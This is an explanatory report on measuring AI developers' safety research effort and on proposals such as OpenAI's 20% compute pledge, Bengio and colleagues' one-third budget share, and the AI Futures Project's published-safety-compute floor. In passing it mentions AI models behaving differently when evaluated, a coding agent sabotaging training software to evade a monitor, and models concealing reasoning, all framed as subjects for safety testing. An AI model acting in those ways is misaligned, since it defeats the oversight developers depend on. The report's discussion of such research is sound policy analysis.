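# A common standard for reporting AI safety research effort: proposals and obstacles

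## What safety effort is and how it is counted today

Safety effort is the staff, money, computing power or finished work that an organisation puts into making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. AI companies, regulators, and the foundations and governments that fund research all treat it as a quantity. For example, a company may claim to employ a certain number of safety researchers or promise a percentage of its chips to safety work. But these groups have no shared definition of what counts, no common unit and no agreed rule for adding it up, so two similar figures may describe different things. A common reporting standard would provide all three.

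Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do capabilities research, which is meant to make models more capable. Finding a better way to train a model to write software is an example, whatever its effect on safety. They also do safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm, for example by testing whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is evaluating it. Both kinds of research use compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs models. Companies measure compute in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or cost, and a single large training run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks.

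Much work serves both safety and capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it a more useful product. This is called dual-use work, though elsewhere the term usually means technology with both civil and military uses. Anyone counting safety effort has to decide how much of this work to include.

The most commonly quoted figure is the safety share, which is safety effort divided by some total. It can't be interpreted unless the total is named. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer with an assumed compute split of 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. This developer could truthfully report a safety share of 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent (5 out of 55) of research compute.

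### Who wants a comparable figure

In the autumn of 2026 the most specific demands came from people who want to slow, or "pace", frontier development by limiting compute for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute and publish how it divides between capabilities and everything else. In their worked example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and customers then get 51 percent. A regulator could not use these disclosures unless every company drew the line between capabilities and everything else in the same place. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define that line in a way that reasonable experts would apply alike and that still works when companies relabel projects to escape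 it.

Both proposals define only capabilities, and the rest includes much more than safety effort, such as serving customers. In the paced example, 29 percent of compute is left after capabilities and customers, and safety research would have to share that with the company's other work.

Gan's model shows why a regulator might care about the exact numbers. He asks whether extra safety compute should come from capabilities research or from what customers get, and in his calibration the answer depends on how much compute research already uses. Above about 64 percent of all compute, taking it from research does less harm, whatever customers could do with the chips. Gan also has the regulator set the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the baseline case, learning whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce the worst loss from that early commitment. Learning whether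 safety compute also advanced capabilities removed the loss entirely, a gain worth 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe probability. These probabilities are scenario inputs, not forecasts, but the results suggest that information about dual-use work is more valuable for this decision than information about how productive safety research is.

Other people need the figure for smaller decisions. Investors want to know what a company spends on work that may never earn anything. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic tells them in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A foundation choosing its next grant needs to know how many people already work on a problem, and whether companies would do the work anyway.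 Staff and applicants want to check an employer's claims before they commit years to it. Developers can use the figure too, because a company that will slow down only if its rivals do needs to see what they are doing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's position on pacing as a willingness to slow down only if its rivals do.

### Counting people

The best-known headcount comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March that Mint reprinted. After the AI labs declined to give her figures on their personnel, Olson turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and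 trustworthy, at most 3.4 percent of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

Glass.ai counted people who work on aligning models with human values, on security, and on keeping chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also included people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who look for bugs in return for rewards, and safety "fellows" on temporary contracts. Some of these people would not appear on any payroll, so the count is too high in places. It is too low in others, because a search can miss safety researchers whose LinkedIn pages give little detail. Olson calls the count a rough approximation, and outsiders cannot tell which error is larger.

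OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, and all three again declined to supply better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the only substantive objection. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff there, but Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team, "not siloed into one function", so that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection is fair, since a search by job title will miss an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards. But it also makes the claim impossible to check, because a company that says safety is part of every team can choose its own count. Anthropic says on its website that "hundreds of people" there work on safeguarding against AI's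 risks, which may well be true but is hard to use without knowing whom the company included.

Comparing Glass.ai's count with another shows how much the choice of boundary affects the total. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the whole field of technical AI safety research at 620 full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person's full working year, so part-time work can be added up). It gives Google DeepMind 30 of them and OpenAI 15, or 45 together. Glass.ai's total, excluding Anthropic's 119, is 254 people at those two companies and xAI combined, and xAI is unlikely to account for the gap.

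Some of the difference is growth between 2025 and March 2026, but most of it must come from the definition. The field count is based partly on published research agendas and output, and it covers teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It mostly excludes security staff, content policy staff and engineers who do safety work only part of the time. Its figures for earlier years are even less reliable, because the method applies an organisation's present headcount to every year since its founding. As a result, it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

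The companies have been more willing to answer a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year and surveys them as part of the grading. The survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, had 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on the use of models inside the company, and 9 on "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded. The other four companies in the index, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, did not.

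Seven outside experts use the survey answers and public documents to grade each company from A to F in six domains, which rest on 37 indicators. None of the indicators has staff numbers, spending or compute in its title; the closest are "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Supporting External Safety Research". The graders do sometimes judge staffing, as when Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But the overall grade, which is a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doesn't show which of the two has larger safety teams relative to its size.

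### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for its own safety effort, which no company had given Olson. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, and how it allocates compute, including the share that goes to safety.

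Reporters working from the same post described that share in incompatible ways. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, said that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Scripps News used almost the same words. On that account, the numerator is monitoring and the total might be every chip the company runs, including those used to serve customers.

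Reuters gave a different account, which is the better guide. Its story, carried by The Business Times as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That figure covers safety work in general, as a share of research compute only. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same total and dates the week to 13–20 July. The 12 percent is a share of a smaller total, the compute used for "AI-driven" R&D, which is research that AI itself carries out. Because the two percentages have different totals, they do not form a range of "between 6 and 12 percent". The word "monitoring" may have come by mistake from the part of the post on overseeing agents.

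EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research, which would mean the figure doesn't measure safety work. Reuters, Mint and the Indian Express all interpret it as a safety share, and EconoTimes is probably wrong. Still, professional reporters interpreted the two percentages in three different ways.

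If the Reuters reading holds and the larger total includes AI-driven research, the rest of Anthropic's research must have a safety share below 6 percent to bring the average down. If AI-driven work took a quarter of research compute, for example, it would contribute 3 of the 6 percentage points, and the rest would have a safety share of 4 percent. The safety share of AI-driven work would then be three times that of the rest.

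Anthropic attached several cautions to the figures. It counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, which lowers the safety share, so the company calls the result conservative. Someone still has to judge which projects advance both equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two more cautions. Compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, and companies have no standard method for measuring that investment. The figures also cover only a single week, so one large training run starting or ending could shift the share noticeably.

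Still, Anthropic's figure is the most usable that any of these companies has published, because it has a stated total, a date and a rule for dual-use work. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly and suggests that other labs do the same. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such metrics, and it expects the numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

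### Money

A securities filing is the natural place to look for a spending figure, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there. Anthropic made its prospectus public in late October 2026, ahead of a planned Nasdaq listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, it would be the first standalone frontier developer to list, and OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year. There is not yet a second set of accounts to compare with Anthropic's.

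Anthropic's IPO filing has no separate line for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists three main costs. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic pays to run Claude for paying customers. R&D is mostly compute for training and research, plus the company's internal use of its models. Sales and marketing includes the cut that resellers take. Safety research presumably falls under R&D. Anthropic writes that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The draft that Reuters reviewed earlier also gave no figure for safety research.

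The filing does include a total. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it, about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use. The September disclosure can then be restated as a share of all compute. If safety work takes 6 percent of research compute, and research takes two thirds of all compute, safety work takes roughly 4 percent of the whole. This calculation is crude because it mixes dollars with chip time and a half-year with a single week, and it treats internal use as research. But it gives a sense of how much the safety share depends on the total used. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against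 $433 million in 2023. At that scale, one percentage point of all compute is worth about $100 million a quarter.

Safety's share of total compute can also change while its share of research compute stays the same. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a developer kept safety at 6 percent of research compute through such a change, safety would fall from 4.5 to 3 percent of all compute because serving customers took up a larger share.

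Funders' spending is harder to measure than company headcounts, because governments and foundations announce budgets and grants one at a time and under their own labels. In 2023, for example, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. This was clearly public money for safety, but it was the start-up budget of one body, and adding it to a foundation's grants for university research would require deciding whether a government's testing of companies' models counts as research. The closest thing to a field-wide total is the field count's 620 FTEs, a count of people rather than spending.

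### Papers

Anyone can count published papers, even when companies do not disclose their safety effort. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research. Advocates have often quoted the figure since. It describes how much attention researchers in general gave to safety, but it is a poor guide to what any one company does, because it covers AI research worldwide, most of which comes from universities and from companies that will never train a frontier model. It also covers an earlier period and leaves unpublished work out of both the safety count and the total.

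### Which figures can be compared

| Figure | Source | Unit | Total | Boundary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 373 | Glass.ai, in Olson | People | More than 11,000 employees at four companies | Wide: alignment, security and user wellbeing, with some outsiders and temporary fellows | March 2026 |
| 620 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | FTEs | None; a sum over the field | Narrow: mainly teams working full time on technical safety | 2025 |
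| About 6% | Anthropic, in The Business Times | Compute | Anthropic's compute for AI R&D | Safety work; ties count as capability | 13–20 July 2026 |
| About 12% | Anthropic, in Mint | Compute | Anthropic's compute for AI-driven R&D | Safety work; ties count as capability | 13–20 July 2026 |
| No safety figure | Anthropic's filing, in Tom's Hardware | Dollars | $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure | Safety not separated from other R&D | First half of 2026 |
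| £100 million | British government | Money | None | Start-up budget of one public body | 2023 |
| About 2% | Emerging Technology Observatory | Papers | Published AI research worldwide | Papers classed as safety research | 2024 |

Few of these figures can be compared with each other. Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent can, because they cover the same company and week and use the same rule for ties. Glass.ai's counts for its four companies can also be compared, though a company whose employees keep fuller public profiles will look more focused on safety than it is. Anthropic's later disclosures should be comparable with its first if the company keeps its definitions, and each year's field count should be comparable with the next if its definitions also stay the same.

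The figures in different rows of the table are not directly comparable. Glass.ai's 3.4 percent is a share of all staff at four companies, including sales and legal, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of one company's research chips. The 373 and 620 do not show that four companies employ more than half of the world's safety researchers, because the 620 excludes many of the people counted in the 373. Anthropic's 6 percent also does not show that it fell short of the 20 percent OpenAI promised in 2023, which was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by that date, to be spent over four years.

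## Proposals for a minimum share of resources for safety

A safety floor is a minimum safety share that a developer must meet, such as a fifth of its compute or a third of its research budget. Some proposals would only have companies publish the share they choose. The economic argument for both approaches is that a company pays for all of its safety research, but most of the benefit goes to others. If a new testing method prevents a disaster, it benefits everyone the disaster would have harmed, as well as rival companies that copy the method. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore do less safety research than the public would want, even if its managers take the danger seriously.

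*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues that *Science* published in 2024, argues that until better safety methods exist, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who will take that risk. A mandatory minimum share for safety eases this choice, because a company that moves chips to safety no longer loses ground to rivals that must do the same. It can still lose ground to developers the rule doesn't cover, for instance in another country.

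Gan sees signs in Anthropic's prospectus that the company underinvests in safety. Anthropic says customer demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply, yet it uses much of its compute for research. Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would move some of that compute to safety. The inference is plausible, though a company betting on future profits might make the same choice even without rivals.

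Publishing a figure is easier to justify, because a company can be shown to have broken a promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to safety, but not a promise to "prioritise safety". Outsiders can already estimate some of the totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute the largest frontier developers use for R&D and for inference (running finished models). But only the companies know what each experiment was for, so a figure for safety has to come from them.

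### A third of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They argue that more compute and bigger models make AI more capable but won't by themselves solve the open safety problems, which need dedicated research and perhaps breakthroughs.

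The third would cover nine research areas. Five of them aim at making AI reliably safe:

- overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers
- making models behave predictably in new situations
- understanding how models work inside
- reducing bias and reflecting the values of many populations
- preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory

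The other four would help governments manage the risks or limit the damage when safety measures fail. They are testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model is inclined to use them, assessing risk in society as a whole, and building defences against AI-enabled attacks.

This boundary is wide enough that a company selling software for detecting cyberattacks could count the software's development as a defence against AI-enabled attacks, and a company adapting its chatbot for new countries could count some of that work as reflecting more people's values. A wider boundary makes it easier to reach a third. Anthropic's 6 percent can't be compared directly with the 33 percent, because it is a share of compute, while Bengio and colleagues ask for a share of the budget.

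The total is also loosely defined. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If all other R&D counts as capabilities research, capabilities would get twice as much as safety, which is only loosely comparable. If capabilities research also gets about a third, the remaining third goes to something they don't name, perhaps product development. They give no start date. They also want governments to require incident reports, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use, but they don't ask for reports on safety spending.

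### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise by a company in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The post announced a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

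The wording clearly excludes compute acquired after July 2023, which makes the promise much smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of the total after four years. Readers could easily miss this. The South China Morning Post's headline was about the mission using a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and its article described the total as the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

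OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, or say whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It also did not say how it would spread the 20 percent over four years. A source cited in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said the team itself never found out. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

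By May 2024, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, reassigning the remaining members, about 25 people. Six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

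Later in 2024 OpenAI said in a letter that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the whole company and that it was still keeping to it. The 2023 post only partly supports this account. OpenAI did write that it expected many teams to contribute, but it dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligent systems and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, the commitment is easier to meet than the one OpenAI announced.

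Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the dispute, because the two sides were describing different things. Kahn's sources knew what one team had received, which doesn't rule out large amounts of qualifying work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI could have added that work up but published no total. Outsiders would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects it counted and how much compute those projects had used so far, and they knew none of this. Former employees also had reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's separation agreements threatened their vested equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he hadn't known about this and that OpenAI would fix it. The four years also don't end until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI could still say that it will provide most of the compute by then.

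A more recent 20 percent figure could add to the confusion. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs. Monitoring would count if the pledge covers everything the company does for safety, but it is an operating cost and not the research OpenAI promised in 2023. The 20 percent is also measured against the original workload, so it is about 17 percent of the combined total.

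### Moving resources when a threshold is passed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes moving resources only once a specific danger appears. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to prepare for pacing AI-driven research. IFP considers "pacing" too vague and proposes a definition in which experts would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to one of two other uses. One is spreading the benefits of AI, by serving customers or building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The other is making further automation safer, through research on the models or by strengthening society's defences.

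IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines in advance on the right split between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would include plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP gives no percentage and does not claim that today's automation justifies such a shift.

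A company could comply with this by selling more of its existing product and spending nothing extra on safety, so it does not set a minimum for safety spending. That is acceptable if the aim is only to slow the riskiest research, but someone who thinks there is too little safety research would want more.

The scheme needs categories that companies don't report now. A regulator would have to separate AI-run research from research that people direct, and risky AI-run research from the rest. It would then have to track whether the resources went to customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences. IFP also recommends that companies publish a breakdown of their compute, but its categories are technical tasks: initial training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other later training, R&D other than training, and commercial inference. Companies would also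 publish the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones.

None of those tasks is specific to safety. For example, OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them, and in this breakdown that work would be counted with training a model to write better code. A company could move a tenth of its compute from capabilities to safety without changing any published number. IFP would also keep this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal duties for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. It does want CAISI to place staff inside the companies, and those staff might see what the published figures leave out.

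### Gan's model of who should pay

More compute for safety means less for customers or capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from the 50/5/45 split already described and models one developer over 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

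The pace of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share of compute slows it to about 71 percent of its former pace, and the developer finishes 4.1 months late. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the company has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

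In Gan's model, danger builds up with each month spent at a dangerous level of capability and with each step to a stronger model. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the starting allocation, H is about 1.39, so the probability is about 75 percent.

If the compute for safety comes out of customer service, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes out of capabilities research, new capabilities arrive later. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models exist, although the developer also spends longer with each model it has. A unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers. But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research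 will free up when it finishes.

The answer depends on how much is lost by finishing late. If customers could use all the released chips at once, the loss is large and it is better to take the compute from customers. If customers could not use the chips, for example because they suit only training, it is better to take it from research. Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts, in which paying customers received at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, and concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from research. The rest of the spending includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be low enough to reverse the conclusion. A different assumption about how quickly customers' gains from extra compute tail off could also reverse it, and Gan calls this assumption a choice, not an estimate.

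Gan's main results limit customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

| Plan | Capabilities research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting allocation | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Fixed share, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Best fixed share if customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
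| Early safety spending, customers pay | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

The last plan produces the fall from 75 to 51 percent. Early spending works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and there is less compute to divide.

The 75 percent starting risk is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed its own minimum for compute spent on safety research that companies make public. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, a figure from the same example. Gan's model is built on the assumption that safety compute works, so it can't be used as evidence that it does. If the starting risk is 25 percent, early safety spending lowers it to 14 percent.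 In both cases the plan removes about half of H, so the drop in risk depends on the starting risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the risk at the starting allocation is 97.9 percent, and a fixed safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. The answer on who should pay is more robust because it doesn't depend on the starting risk.

A law or pledge would probably fix one percentage before anyone knew how well safety research works. Gan tests this approach on 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, a share fixed in advance comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed share a fully informed regulator could have chosen. But the comparison is only with other fixed shares. In the table, the fixed share paid for by customers leaves the risk almost 7 points higher than early spending does.

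In the other three versions, each unit of safety compute also does a fifth of a unit's worth of capabilities research, and these versions produce the 5.9-point loss mentioned earlier. Adding this side effect to Gan's baseline raises the risk by only 0.6 points. The loss arises mainly because the regulator misses a chance to require more safety compute. Capabilities still advance quickly, so customers give up less than the regulator expected, and it could have required more without exceeding the sacrifice it had expected of them. Measuring the side effect would take an apportionment rule, a fixed way of splitting dual-use projects. Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the division of compute, and he acknowledges that developers don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

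### Whether any percentage is arbitrary

None of the round numbers comes with a derivation. Bengio and colleagues justify a third by comparing it with capabilities funding, and OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for a fifth. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, does try to justify 25 percent, by comparison with nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, even at the low end. The ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and by ptd's figures GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

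The analogy is weak. The nuclear figure is the price of containment buildings and backup systems, which engineers know a safe plant needs and know how to build. AI developers don't yet know what a safe system needs, and much of the money would go to finding out. ptd admits that 25 percent is obviously not enough but defends it as a politically achievable precedent, which is a better argument than the nuclear one.

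Gan's model does derive a percentage, but the result depends on how much service customers may lose. If they may lose 11.5 percent, the best safety share to fix in advance is 14.5 percent of all compute. The best share rises to 30.5 percent if they may lose 34.5 percent, and to 41.5 percent if they may lose 69.1 percent, assuming that customers can use all the compute that research releases. The model replaces an arbitrary choice of safety share with an arbitrary choice of how much service customers may lose, although the public is probably better placed to debate the second choice.

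The two proposals also differ on timing. ptd wants the share to rise as models become more capable, while Gan's best plans start high and fall. Gan would reverse the order only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. That is plausible, because researchers may learn much more from studying a dangerous model than a weak one. But a floor that rises with capability needs a reason like this, because early work protects against more risk in Gan's model.

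Even an agreed percentage doesn't settle what a company must do. In Gan's starting allocation, a developer could raise safety to a third of research compute by taking chips from capabilities research, which would leave 36.7 percent of its compute for capabilities, 18.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. It could also take the chips from customers, which would leave 50 percent for capabilities and 25 percent each for safety and customers. The developer would report the same safety share either way, but only the first option would slow its capabilities research.

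The charge of arbitrariness is therefore a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as the amount of safety research that would be enough, but it is a weaker objection to using one as a promise. The dispute over OpenAI's pledge was about what the 20 percent covered and when it was due, never about why the company had chosen 20 rather than 15 or 25. OpenAI could have specified the coverage and the deadline in the original announcement.

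## The proposal to publish safety work instead of classifying it

Even if OpenAI had listed the projects its 20 percent covered, a regulator enforcing that commitment would have had to judge whether each project was safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post of August 2026, proposes avoiding that judgement by requiring a company to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish whatever it did with that compute. A regulator could check that the company had published its work much more easily than it could check what the work was for.

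Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. The group's earlier report, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls on the US and China to pause frontier research together for a time, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The group drafted the domestic version in about a week, after the employees' open letter on pacing, and calls it tentative. The group says the publication rule was inspired by Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic but posts on his own behalf.

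### The two floors

The rule is part of one of four options for slowing US developers. The group would prefer a limit on each company's risk if auditors could assess risk well enough. Under this option, a company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and, eventually, at least 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, compared with 20 percent in Dean and Larsen's paced example. By the crude calculation given earlier, Anthropic's safety work uses roughly 4 percent of its compute, so Anthropic would have to do about six times as much and publish all of it.

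The group would start the safety floor at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies in effect used it all for capabilities. Companies would publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute, along with all the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A researcher who needed to withhold more could appeal to third-party auditors, who would see the full records and would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities advance was published. The government would adjust these terms until the research seemed to produce safety progress without much capabilities progress, and then raise the floor towards 25 percent. The group wants a pilot now, at 5 to 20 percent, mainly because nobody has yet worked out the details of the publication terms.

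A company could instead donate the compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. It would then have no say over the experiments, which would remove most of the temptation to cheat. But the regulator would have to decide which nonprofits qualify, including whether one founded by the company's former staff does, and whether an hour on a five-year-old chip counts as much as an hour on a new one.

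### Why publication might deter cheating

The group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and the company will always know more about the mixture than the regulator. Publication makes the mixture matter less, because a company that ran capabilities research on its safety compute would pay the full cost and share the result with every competitor. Flagrant cases would also be easy to spot, since rivals have the expertise to read the code and a reason to complain.

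The cost part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because the floor obliges the company to spend the compute on published work either way. A capabilities project costs no more than a safety project of the same size, so the company will choose whichever benefits it more once published. Rivals get the safety results too, so the rule deters cheating only if a company keeps less of the benefit from a published capabilities result than from a published safety result.

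Published safety work has private rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. He gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would make the practice look more valuable for recruiting than it is.

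Suppose a developer with a large coding business finds a way for its model to check its own work during long tasks. The check also catches some deceptive answers, so the company can truthfully report the project as safety work. If the company kept the method secret, it would earn $100 million from it in a year. Instead it publishes, rivals take six months to copy the method, and the company earns $50 million before its advantage disappears. It could have used the same chips to study whether models conceal their reasoning, which would have brought it perhaps $5 million worth of reputation and recruits. Publication has halved the reward for the capabilities project, but that reward is still ten times the safety project's.

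The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. A company keeps more of the benefit of a published result when it has more chips than its rivals to use it on, when the method suits its own products, or when its engineers know practical details that aren't in the code. Its head start also depends on how soon it must publish, and the group sets no deadline. Requiring publication within days of each run would shorten the head start but would not remove the other advantages.

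The capabilities result in this example also reaches everyone else, including developers in countries with no floor. Someone who wants to slow the whole frontier might prefer that the company had kept it secret. The group sees a similar problem with publishing all AI research. It recommends doing so in *Plan A*, as part of a deal with China, but is less keen on the US doing it alone, unless Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post about *Plan A*, supports the wider rule. If everything were published, no regulator would have to sort research to decide what to publish, but publication would not show how much of the research was for safety.

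The group does allow for some leakage. When it models the effect of the floors, it assumes that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capabilities would. That is a leakage of one fifth, the same fraction that Gan tests, and it doubles the 5 percent officially left for capabilities. If progress follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, capabilities would advance about 41 percent faster than the official split implies. The group assumed this fraction rather than measuring it, and it could be much higher for a company that chose its projects as in the example.

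### Safety research that needs secret code

The publication rule can also discourage useful safety research. Suppose a company's researchers want to know whether its monitoring system would catch its newest coding agent sabotaging the software that trains the next model. A realistic test needs the actual agent, monitor and training software, so publishing the code would show rivals how the company trains its models.

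The researchers could run the test on an older model with made-up software and publish everything, but the result might not hold for the system the company uses. The group calls this the main drawback of strict publication, because companies will keep their production code out of studies they have to publish. It says it is unsure about the best terms, which is one reason to start at 5 percent.

They could also ask an auditor to let them withhold the code, but outsiders would then see the result without being able to repeat the test. The auditor would also have to decide whether the withheld code contained a capabilities advance, the kind of judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary. The rule still saves a great deal of work if only a few studies a year need this, but if the best studies usually need it, auditors will do much the same work as a regulator would have done without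 the rule.

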